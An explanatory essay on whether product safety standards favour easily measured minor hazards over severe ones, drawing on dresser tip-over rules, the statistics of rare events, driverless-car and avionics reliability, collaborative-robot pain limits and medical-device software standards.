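# Why safety standards end up codifying measurable minor hazards over severe ones

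## What is a safety standard, and how does a hazard get into one?

A safety standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, process or organisation precisely enough that someone can check whether it meets them. Standards exist for furniture, medical devices and industrial machinery, and committees have recently begun writing them for artificial intelligence. A standard usually starts from a broad worry, such as furniture falling on children, and ends with a much narrower requirement, such as the weight a drawer must bear for a fixed time. This narrowing may favour hazards that are easy to measure over those that do the most harm.

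### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary of safety standards comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both bring together standards bodies from around the world. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. Their joint guide for people who draft safety standards, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

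For example, a dresser that can fall forward is a hazard, and a child's crushed chest is the harm. The probability of that harm depends on how many small children live with such dressers, how often one falls, and whether an adult is close enough to lift it off, but these factors don't change the severity.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still have hazards. A tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context on its current values, which means someone has to judge which risks qualify. Manufacturers often do this with a grid of severity against likelihood. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives a typical one, in which severity runs from "negligible" (no injury, or temporary discomfort) to "significant" (serious injury, permanent impairment or death) and likelihood from "unlikely"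 to "very likely". A rare death and an everyday bruise sit in opposite corners of that grid, and whether they get the same rating depends on the manufacturer's policy about which risks it will accept.

Safety engineers traditionally worried about harm to health, property and the environment, mostly from direct physical damage. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" in AI now also covers milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing, and much larger ones, such as threats to human existence. If they are right, a committee writing an AI standard has to choose among hazards that differ much more in severity than those a furniture committee faces.

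### Laws, regulations and standards

Laws, regulations and voluntary standards differ in who has to obey them. A legislature passes a law, and a government agency issues a regulation under powers that a law gives it. Both are binding. A committee at a standards organisation, usually made up of company engineers and other specialists, writes a voluntary standard. ISO/IEC note in their drafting rules that a standard isn't binding by itself but becomes binding when legislation or a contract refers to it.

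The European Union's harmonised standards fall between voluntary and mandatory. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard, and once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding law. A company may comply another way, but then it has to demonstrate compliance itself.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write most of these standards, including those for the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body, develops measurement methods and publishes voluntary guidance, including a framework for managing AI risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices and judges whether they are safe and effective enough to sell.

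### One hazard, from first reports to finished products

Falling dressers are a useful example because the record is unusually complete and includes a voluntary standard, a regulation and a law. At least 199 children in the United States died between January 2000 and April 2022 when a dresser, wardrobe or similar unit tipped over, according to *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022) by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods. Of them, 171 were three years old or younger. ASTM International, a private standards organisation, first published the main American standard for this furniture in 2000.

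Someone first has to notice the hazard and raise it. CPSC knew about the deaths because it buys death certificates, investigates individual reports and collects records from a sample of about 100 hospitals. A system like that could easily miss a harm that takes twenty years to appear or that no doctor connects with a product. An empty accident record can also mislead, and ISO/IEC warn drafters that few or mild accidents do not necessarily imply a low risk.

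Noticing a hazard isn't enough to start a project, either. ASTM has its own procedures, but those of ISO and IEC illustrate the obstacles. Under the rules that ISO/IEC (2026) set for their technical committees, only certain parties can propose a new standard: mainly national standards bodies, other committees, senior management, and outside organisations with a particular kind of formal liaison. A bereaved parent would have to persuade one of them. The proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least four or five of those countries, depending on the committee's size, have to supply experts. The management board can relax the second condition where very few countries have the knowledge. Committees can also list an idea about an immature technology as a "preliminary" item, but it lapses if it makes no progress within 24 months. A proposal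 to address a serious hazard that few people know how to work on could fail at any of these points.

Next, the committee decides which products the standard will cover. Under the current American rule, as CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units* describes it, a free-standing unit counts only if it is at least 27 inches high, weighs at least 30 pounds and encloses at least 3.2 cubic feet. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) explains two of these thresholds. ASTM took the volume from the smallest unit of that height known to have been involved in a death, and CPSC knew of no deaths or serious injuries from units under 30 pounds. The committee left out smaller-volume units even though some had tipped over in nonfatal incidents, so at this step it did put severe harms ahead of milder ones.

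The next step is to turn the worry into a requirement with a test, a limit or a required action. ISO and IEC allow only requirements that someone can objectively verify. A laboratory can't test "must not tip over" until someone specifies the floor, the contents of the drawers and the weight of the child. The 2019 version of the ASTM standard had two stability tests, both using an empty dresser on a hard, level floor. In one, the tester opened every drawer. In the other, the tester opened only one drawer and hung about 50 pounds on it, roughly the weight of a five-year-old.

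Both tests are cheap to describe and easy to repeat. They also look rather unlike the accidents. CPSC examined the 95 child deaths in which a dresser fell without a television on it, and found the following wherever the reports gave the detail:

| Circumstance of the death | Deaths with this detail on record | Deaths that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Drawers partly or completely full | 56 | 53 |
| Dresser standing on carpet or a rug | 58 | 47 |
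| Child climbing on the dresser | 49 | 37 |

Filled drawers, carpet and climbing all make a dresser less stable, and a climbing child can exert more force than their own weight. A standard addressed tip-overs and set specific tests for them, but the tests mostly left out the conditions in which children were dying. Such a gap is harder to notice than the omission of a whole hazard, because someone skimming the standard would have found the word "stability" in it.

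Once a standard is drafted, the committee has to agree on it. At ISO and IEC, the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus, which means no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous, and objectors have no veto. The draft then goes to a formal vote and passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. The central office cancels projects that haven't reached the final approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A disputed requirement can therefore be lost because the argument lasts until the project is cancelled, or because the committee deletes it to save the rest of the draft.

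A similar stalemate happened with dressers. The ASTM subcommittee discussed and balloted changes to its 2019 standard, but ASTM had not updated it by November 2022. CPSC then issued its own regulation. In December 2022 Congress passed the STURDY law, which required "objective, repeatable, reproducible, and measurable tests" covering carpet, filled drawers, several drawers open at once and the force of a moving child. ASTM approved a revised standard about five weeks after the president signed the law. In April 2023 CPSC voted 3–1 to make that standard mandatory in place of its own regulation, which never took effect. Parents' groups and the furniture industry had both asked for this. Commissioner Richard Trumka called the decision a grave error that increased children's risk of death.

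The revised standard, as CPSC describes it, has three tests. The unit must stay upright for 30 seconds with all its drawers open, and with the drawers filled at 8.5 pounds per cubic foot if they make up at least half the storage space. It must withstand a 10-pound horizontal pull. It must also hold 60 pounds on the edge of an open drawer while a block 0.43 inches thick tilts it forward, as carpet would. These tests are far closer to conditions in a real bedroom, but they are still proxies, and not all of them cover what a child can do. CPSC's staff cited a study in which children aged two to five could pull with a force of 6 to 26 pounds, so some could pull more than twice as hard as the test does. The staff also described the 60 pounds as a child's static weight, but a child moves while climbing.

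The last step is conformity assessment, which checks products against the requirements. Every manufacturer or importer has to certify that its dressers comply. The law requires testing by an outside laboratory only for dressers designed primarily for children aged 12 or younger. Most dressers are general household furniture, even though small children are the ones who die under them. The rule also covers only units made after September 1, 2023. CPSC estimated that Americans had about 230 million units in use in 2021, with an average life of 15 years, so the hazard will remain in homes long after the standard took effect.

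### The claim under test

The testable version of the initial suspicion is that, of two hazards, the one that is easier to measure is more likely to become a specific requirement, even if the other is worse.

The best evidence would be pairs of hazards that the same body considered for the same product, where the milder one got a test and the worse one got a general sentence or nothing. It would help a lot if the drafters had recorded that they omitted the worse hazard for lack of a test, or if a requirement appeared soon after someone invented a way to measure a hazard that people considered no more dangerous than before. A count of requirements alone would be weak evidence, since a single requirement may cover a very serious hazard and twenty may cover trivial ones.

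The claim would be weaker if regulators wrote strict, specific rules for severe hazards that they measure badly, or if severe hazards with good tests went without requirements for years. It would also be weaker if cost, industry pressure, public alarm and legal powers explained the pattern just as well, so that measurability added little.

The dresser case is weaker support for the claim than it first appears. The 2019 tests left out conditions such as carpet and clothes in the drawers, but these weren't hard to measure. A thin block can stand in for carpet and a set weight per cubic foot for clothes, and once Congress insisted, a standard with both was ready within weeks. Difficulty of measurement therefore can't explain most of the delay. Disagreement inside ASTM or the cost of redesigning furniture seems a likelier explanation, although CPSC's documents don't show which.

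Button batteries are a similar case. Children swallow them, and BCLP's *CPSC publishes mandatory safety rule for consumer products that use button cell*, a law firm's summary, reports a toll of 32 deaths and about 54,300 emergency-room visits from 2011 to March 2023. Laboratories don't test swallowing, so the standard that CPSC made mandatory in 2023 limits access to the battery by requiring that the compartment take a tool or two separate, simultaneous hand movements to open. A severe harm can get a precise requirement if drafters find a physical proxy close to its cause. The real test of the claim is hazards that lack such a proxy.

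### "Minor" means minor per event

A minor hazard, in this argument, is one whose typical event does little damage. It may still do a great deal of damage overall. Ignoring differences between individual events, the expected total is

total harm = number of people exposed × probability per person × severity per event.

Suppose ten million people own an appliance. Each year, its hot handle burns one owner in 100 and an electrical fault kills one in a million, which makes 100,000 burns and 10 deaths. If one death is as bad as 5,000 burns, the burns do twice as much total harm as the deaths, and a committee would be right to deal with the handle first. If one death is as bad as 20,000 burns, the deaths do twice as much harm. The two hazards are equally harmful at 10,000 burns to a death. Measurement alone can't determine which hazard is worse, because how many burns are as bad as a death is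 a value judgement.

For dressers, the same calculation gives a less even result. Emergency departments treated an estimated 3,800 children a year for tip-over injuries between 2006 and 2021, and sent 93 per cent of them home. Recorded deaths averaged about nine a year over a slightly longer period, and CPSC treats that count as a minimum. That is roughly 400 treated-and-released injuries for each death, and most people would probably say the deaths matter more. A more stable dresser prevents both, so writing the standard didn't require choosing between them. Where two hazards need separate requirements and compete for a committee's time, favouring the minor one is a mistake only if the severe one does more harm in total, or if there is some other reason to give the worst outcomes extra weight.

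## Why are rare, severe harms so much harder to measure than common, minor ones?

Testing can show how often a product causes harm only if it includes enough trials for the harm to appear, or for its absence to be good evidence that the harm is rare. Rare harms need far more trials than common ones, and a harm's severity doesn't reduce the number needed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a laboratory uses a product n times and nothing goes wrong. The probability of harm per use, p, may still be above zero. If the uses are independent and equally risky, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

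(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to fellow surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their keyhole operations. Under this rule, a surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent. The same arithmetic limits what a drug trial can detect.

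Suppose a product has two hazards. Hazard A occurs once in 100 uses and causes 1 unit of harm, while Hazard B occurs once in 100,000 uses and causes 10,000 units.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per use | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Clean trials needed to show that the hazard is rarer than this | about 300 | about 300,000 |
| Chance that it appears at least once in 300 trials | 95% | 0.3% |

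Suppose hazard A occurs once in 100 uses and does 1 unit of harm each time, while hazard B occurs once in 100,000 uses and does 10,000 units. B does ten times as much harm per use on average, but detecting it takes a thousand times as many trials. A laboratory that can afford 300 trials will almost certainly find A and miss B. Finding no cases of B would only show that B probably occurs less than once in 100 uses. At that rate, B would do an average of 100 units of harm per use, a thousand times its real average, so the result is close to worthless, though easy to mistake for good news.

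If a hazard has severity s and does expected harm H per use, its probability per use is p = H/s, and the number of clean trials needed is 3/p = 3s/H. Among hazards that do equal harm on average, the number of trials needed is therefore proportional to severity. Even an unbiased committee could end up with much better data on the minor hazards.

Rare, severe harms are harder to measure only when testers have to wait for them to happen by chance. A dresser that can't hold 60 pounds on an open drawer will tip over almost every time it's tested with that weight, so one trial is enough to reveal the hazard, however badly it might injure a child.

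### How far a driverless car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

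Real cars will sometimes kill people, so Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions. The table gives the miles needed for each.

| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events at all, that the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
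| That cars 20% better than human drivers really are better, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the second row come from needing to observe about 96 events, whatever the hazard. That takes 9,600 uses for hazard A and 9.6 million for hazard B. Small improvements are even harder to detect. If the cars cut deaths by only 5 per cent, the distance needed rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

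The evidence has since arrived in roughly the order the table implies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, cites an analysis of the taxi operator Waymo that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks after only 7.1 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out at about three where human drivers would have had 58. It doesn't compare deaths separately. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over the same distance, which is very few to compare with.

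A large reduction in serious injuries eventually became measurable, but Waymo collected most of the evidence on public roads after launching its service. Kalra and Paddock's warning was about proving safety before release, and it still looks right for deaths.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even this limit leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

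Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to observe a rare software failure through testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

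Testers normally fix bugs as they find them, but progress slows as the remaining bugs get rarer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the rate of improvement in a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent after one fix to under 0.1 per cent after six. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers find and fix the bugs that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the rare ones. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in around 5,000 years of running.

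Regulators have certified systems that they could not fully verify. *Design for Validation* reports that the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority conceded this about the software of the Airbus A320. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the required failure probability for the protection system of a proposed British reactor was a hundred times lower than for one 20 years earlier, although methods of checking such claims had not kept pace.

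Severity, not ease of measurement, determined those numbers, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about standards. The weak point is checking that the numbers are met. Littlewood and Strigini summarise the approach of the aviation software guidance as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, certifying by some other, insufficient method. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that engineers can quantify software reliability only in some cases, so a standard meant for all cases is unlikely to make it an explicit objective.

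### When more trials don't help

A tester who ran 300,000 trials might still learn little about hazard B, because the rule of three assumes that each trial is independent and resembles real use. A laboratory that repeats the same 300 situations a thousand times has learned about only 300 situations. The old dresser tests used empty drawers on a hard floor, so repeating them would have revealed nothing about full drawers on carpet. Waymo's miles are limited in a similar way, because its cities get no appreciable snow and, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, its cars stick to urban roads that the company has already mapped. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody knows how to convert a software failure rate from one environment into a rate for another.

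The number of exposures may also be unknown. In a laboratory, the tester chooses n, which is enough for hazard A, but hazard B will mostly show up in the field, where someone else has to count the exposures. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that nobody does this for most uses of AI. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may have got worse, people may be using them twice as much, or reporting may have improved. For deepfakes, there is no agreed unit to count. It could be files made, people who see them, or situations in which one could do damage. In hiring, nearly all large American companies use applicant-tracking software, but no regulator counts the decisions that AI influences. Hospitals could count every AI output, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient visit where an AI system is running, and each would give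 a different rate for the same injuries.

Santoro is a bit generous in treating driverless cars as the exception. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that only some operators publish their mileage, so studies of crash rates can't cover the rest. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) relies on an industry association's totals of 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025, and has to extrapolate beyond them. The choice of measure can also reverse the apparent trend. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), raw incident counts for driverless cars rose very slightly while incidents per mile in California fell, although neither trend was statistically significant.

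Harms that have never happened are the hardest to measure. Fifty years without a particular disaster puts an upper bound of 3/50, or 6 per cent, on its annual probability, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one every 17 years. A new technology doesn't have even that fifty-year record. A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should still give it a one-in-twelve chance of failing next time.

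Bayesian statistics can give a single estimate from no events, but the estimate depends on a starting assumption, called a prior. After 300 trials with no events, a prior that treats every probability as equally likely gives an estimate of 1 in 302, and another standard prior gives 1 in 602, though both are meant to represent ignorance. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), such priors can lead to conflicting advice.

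### Ways to avoid waiting

One way engineers learn about rare failures without waiting for them is accelerated testing, which concentrates trials where failure is most likely. Suppose hazard B occurs only in a situation that arises once in 1,000 uses, and then in only one of every 100 such situations. Engineers who recreate the situation in a laboratory need about 300 failure-free trials instead of 300,000. But they must know what the situation is and how often it arises, and the trials will tell them nothing about other ways the same harm could happen.

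For many physical products, it is reasonable to infer safety in normal use from tests under greater stress, because a beam that holds two tonnes will also hold one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events, often with no identifiable stress to increase. Testers can instead run software faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A system with ten inputs a second, such as flight control, would need 1.14 million years. Cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

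Fault models break a disaster into smaller failures that people can measure separately. Suppose B requires two safeguards to fail at once, and each fails once in about 316 uses. If they fail independently, B occurs about once in 100,000 uses, and about 950 trials of each safeguard without a failure would support that figure. But if one cause can disable both, B could occur as often as once in 316 uses. The direct way to find out is to watch for joint failures, which again requires the 300,000 trials.

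There is good evidence that this assumption of independence fails for software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that inputs that are hard for one team of programmers tend to be hard for another. Using several versions did improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would imply. Fault models can also overestimate risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 per cent.

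Precursor events are milder, more frequent events that precede a severe one. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars, so about a million miles might be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

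Bishop's shortcut also works only if the ratio of deaths to crashes stays about the same. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have roughly 174 reported crashes per death. If driverless cars had half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to kill, the crash record would improve while deaths rose by half. The mix of crashes does change in Waymo's data. Its injury crashes at intersections are 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48 per cent below. Serious injuries fell by more than injuries in general, so the shift was reassuring, but nobody could have known that from a count of crashes. The precursor must also share a cause with the disaster, and a worker slipping on a wet floor doesn't share one with an explosion.

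Expert elicitation asks people who understand a system to estimate the probability directly, then updates their estimate with any test results. *The Role of Informative Priors* defends this approach as "better to be candid than conservative," because experts usually know something and statisticians shouldn't ignore it. A December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes a related objection to Kalra and Paddock. It argues that nobody would develop a driverless car without abundant precautions, so test miles add to confidence that already exists. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

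The final answer depends heavily on the experts' own beliefs. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, a system must have even odds of running a million hours without failure, but the testers can run it for only a thousand. They can conclude that it meets the requirement only if they more or less believed so before the test. Two panels with different beliefs about hazard B would still disagree after any test they could feasibly run, so a standard that accepted their estimates could pass or fail the same product depending on which panel the manufacturer asked.

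## How do ISO and IEC standards treat hazards that cannot be tested?

ISO and IEC allow standards to include only requirements that someone can objectively verify. The rule is meant to prevent a product's compliance from depending on which experts the manufacturer asked. Taken literally, it would keep the worst untestable hazards out of every ISO and IEC standard, but committees have found ways around it, mostly by putting requirements on the manufacturer's work instead of on the product.

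### What the drafting rules do to a hazard with no test

Clause 5.5 in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives bans subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". It also bars committees from specifying a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim "in a reasonably short time". A manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test. The current edition, published in 2021, left the clause unchanged from 2018.

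There is a good reason to require measurable criteria. If a standard asks only for "adequate strength", a manufacturer could call almost any product adequate, and a buyer who disagreed couldn't settle the matter by measuring anything. But a committee that wants a control system to fail dangerously less than once in a billion hours is making a reliability claim that nobody can test in a reasonably short time, while the same committee is free to limit the temperature of a handle to the nearest degree.

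The rule covers only requirements, which committees write with the word "shall". They can still address an untestable hazard in a recommendation, using "should", but a company can ignore every recommendation in a standard and truthfully claim to conform. Committees can also leave the hazard out. ISO/IEC ask for a standard to be complete only within its own scope, so a committee that can't turn a hazard into something testable can exclude it from the scope and still have a complete standard. For most complicated products, committees may let suppliers publish performance figures instead of meeting limits, but ISO/IEC don't accept this for health and safety.

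ISO/IEC also prefer performance requirements to design requirements. In their example, a committee should set tests of a table's stability and strength rather than require four wooden legs, which leaves room for better designs. Committees should also usually test the finished product rather than set rules for how it is made. That works badly for a severe hazard with no product test, because rules about design and manufacture may be the only ones left. ISO/IEC allow exceptions, such as for pressure vessels, whose manufacture may need inspection. A bad weld can pass a test and fail years later, and the burst can kill everyone nearby. Software standards make a similar exception.

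Conformity assessment must give repeatable and reproducible results, so that a second tester reaches the same verdict as the first. The manufacturer, the customer and an outside body must each be able to do it. Both rules favour measurements, such as force gauge readings, over expert opinion. A committee that wants extra checks, such as a review by independent specialists, is supposed to put them in a separate document and get permission from higher up. But IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, two standards for safety-critical electronics, specify how independent some reviewers must be, so committees evidently have some latitude.

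The consensus rule has a more indirect effect, because opponents of an untestable requirement can attack it both on its merits and for breaking the verifiability rule. Under ISO/IEC rules, a committee's leaders can still record an objection and proceed if they decide that no important interest supports it. A committee that can't settle its technical disputes in time can publish a Technical Specification, a provisional document that needs only a two-thirds vote of the participating members. Measurable hazards also have a small procedural advantage. A project's 36-month limit excludes the time laboratories spend comparing their results, but not the time a committee spends arguing about a hazard with no test.

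### Measuring the onset of pain

ISO/TS 15066, a Technical Specification from 2016, covers in detail collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people instead of standing behind a fence. Roberta Nelson Shea, the committee's convenor, explains in *New ISO guidance ISO/TS 15066 for collaborative robot safety* that members had begun to ask why a robot shouldn't touch a worker if the contact did no harm. To allow contact, they had to decide where, between a light touch and a crushed hand, it became unacceptable.

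*Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, by Nelson Shea, presents a scale that runs from touch through pain and minor injury to irreversible injury, with collaborative operation permitted only below the pain threshold. Many of the specification's limits come from a University of Mainz study for DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. The researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy volunteers, aged 18 to 66, and recorded when each person first felt pain. DGUV considered pain a useful indicator because it generally begins close to the point where injury does. Researchers can also cause pain safely, since a volunteer can stop the machine at once, but they could not run the same experiment on fractures.

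The result was a table of maximum pressures for specific points on the body and maximum forces for larger body regions. A robot may clamp a worker's hand or chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and the abdomen with up to 110. For brief impacts on those areas, the limits are twice as high.

According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, the Mainz study supplied the pressure limits for slow clamping, but many of the other limits came from published literature and had not been checked by experiment. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) put all the limits in an annex labelled "informative" and warned that the values would probably change. The last of several follow-up studies ended in October 2019, when DGUV (2019) judged that there was finally enough data for a verified set. But in one study of 112 volunteers, doctors had ruled out tests on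 the neck muscle because a blow there might damage nerves that control essential functions.

The limits don't rule out pain for everyone, either. DGUV (2024) bases them on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. Taken literally, this means about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the permitted pressure.

A rough measurement was therefore enough to get a detailed limit into the document, and further measurement has followed. In 2023 ISO published *Robotics*, a separate specification for measuring contact forces and pressures and calibrating the instruments. In 2025 it brought the content of ISO/TS 15066 into a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats the safety limits in the two documents as equivalent. The material may not stay in ISO 10218, because Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit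 Content* predicts that ISO/TS 15066 will become a standard of its own. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists a successor on biomechanical thresholds, on which work began in June 2025.

### How the robot standards treat severe injury

To prevent severe injury, the robot standards rely mainly on prohibitions, distance and reliable controls. *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices* requires designers to prevent contact with the skull, eyes and larynx where "reasonably practicable", a phrase hardly more verifiable than "sufficiently strong". The committee seems to have bent its drafting rules to include a severe hazard, which is evidence against the idea that standards simply omit such hazards.

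Force limits also do little to address the danger of what the robot is holding. Nelson Shea gives the example of a weak robot that juggles knives or explosives, which she rules out as a collaborative application. No pain study could have settled that, so it has to be decided in the risk assessment that every installation needs. In an American grid that she reproduces, the highest risk level applies to serious injuries where exposure is high and the worker can't avoid the harm. At that level, the designer has to remove the hazard, limit people's contact with it or install a safeguard, and can't rely mainly on warnings, training or protective clothing.

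One safeguard turns severe injury into a distance. If the robot always stops before anyone reaches it, nobody needs to know how hard it would have hit them. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum separation as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where S_h is how far the person moves before the robot stops, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before triggering it. The Z terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

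Suppose a worker approaches a robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot is moving at 1 metre per second and needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 to brake. In those 0.5 seconds, the worker covers 0.8 metres, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. Adding 0.1 metres for the arm and 0.1 for position errors gives 1.3 metres, the distance at which the robot must react. A tester can check this distance with a stopwatch and a tape measure, regardless of how badly the robot could injure someone.

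The safeguard works only if the sensors and brakes work, so robot standards grade control systems by how rarely they should fail dangerously. The 2025 edition creates a class of weak robots that move at no more than 250 millimetres per second and push with no more than 50 newtons, which is below the Mainz pain limits for every part of the body. IBF Solutions, a compliance consultancy, says these robots usually need only performance level b, which corresponds to 3 to 10 dangerous failures per million hours. Robots that can do more damage must meet a stricter level, commonly d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

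These documents give many more numbers for pain than for severe injury, but the committee did not necessarily put pain first. A blunt contact too weak to hurt is also too weak to break a bone, so the pain limits also serve as a cautious proxy for worse injuries. They no longer work as a proxy when the tool is sharp, the contact is with the head, or the controls fail. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a proposed standard on contact with moving machine parts, also sets limits only for the body up to the shoulders.

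The hazards that the 2025 standard excludes are not consistently the ones that are hard to measure. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) doesn't cover hazards from explosive atmospheres, molten metal, acids or public access, several of which could kill. But it also excludes noise, which anyone can measure with a cheap meter, even though ISO acknowledges that noise could be a significant hazard. A European company that follows the standard still has to show separately that it meets the legal requirements on noise. Some hazards are probably excluded because other committees handle them.

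### Judging a hazard by its consequences

When nobody can estimate a hazard's probability, ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk.

ISO's guidance on the standard lists software failure, sabotage and poorly understood new hazards as examples of hazards whose probability is hard to estimate. One such new hazard was the agent of mad cow disease when scientists knew little about how infectious it was. If the consequences are trivial, the manufacturer can accept the risk. Otherwise it should use a reasonable worst-case probability, and sometimes the simplest choice is to assume that the failure will happen. That assumption puts the hazard in the highest-likelihood column of a severity-likelihood grid until someone has evidence for a lower probability.

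In 2006, IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, made it compulsory to treat the probability of a software failure as 100 per cent if the failure could create a hazard. The manufacturer then put the software in class A if no injury was possible, class B if a non-serious injury was possible, and class C if death or serious injury was possible. Software that could make a pump deliver a fatal overdose was therefore in class C even if it had run for years without a fault. The manufacturer could move it down a class by adding hardware that prevented the overdose, such as a mechanical limit on the flow. A 2015 amendment also let manufacturers count other safeguards outside the software.

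Because a lack of data counts against the manufacturer, a severe hazard with an unknown probability gets more attention than one with good data, which is the reverse of the effect in the original claim. This can waste effort, since a pump that might fail after one obscure sequence of key presses gets the same class as a pump that might fail every week. But the extra requirements for class C cover how the software is developed, such as a documented detailed design for every software unit, and IEC 62304 sets no maximum rate of overdoses.

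### Matching the work to the harm

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates two kinds of failure. Some failures happen because hardware parts wear out at random, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar parts. Others, including all software failures, come from design mistakes that are there from the start, and they happen whenever the right conditions arise.

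Under IEC 61508, engineers give each safety function a level from 1 to 4 based on how much it has to reduce risk, so worse potential harm generally means a higher level. A level 4 function that runs continuously has a target of between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers calculate a rate for the hardware from the failure rates of its components instead of testing for it. An assessor can check the arithmetic and the data, which satisfies the verifiability rule, but this check doesn't establish whether the system will really fail so rarely.

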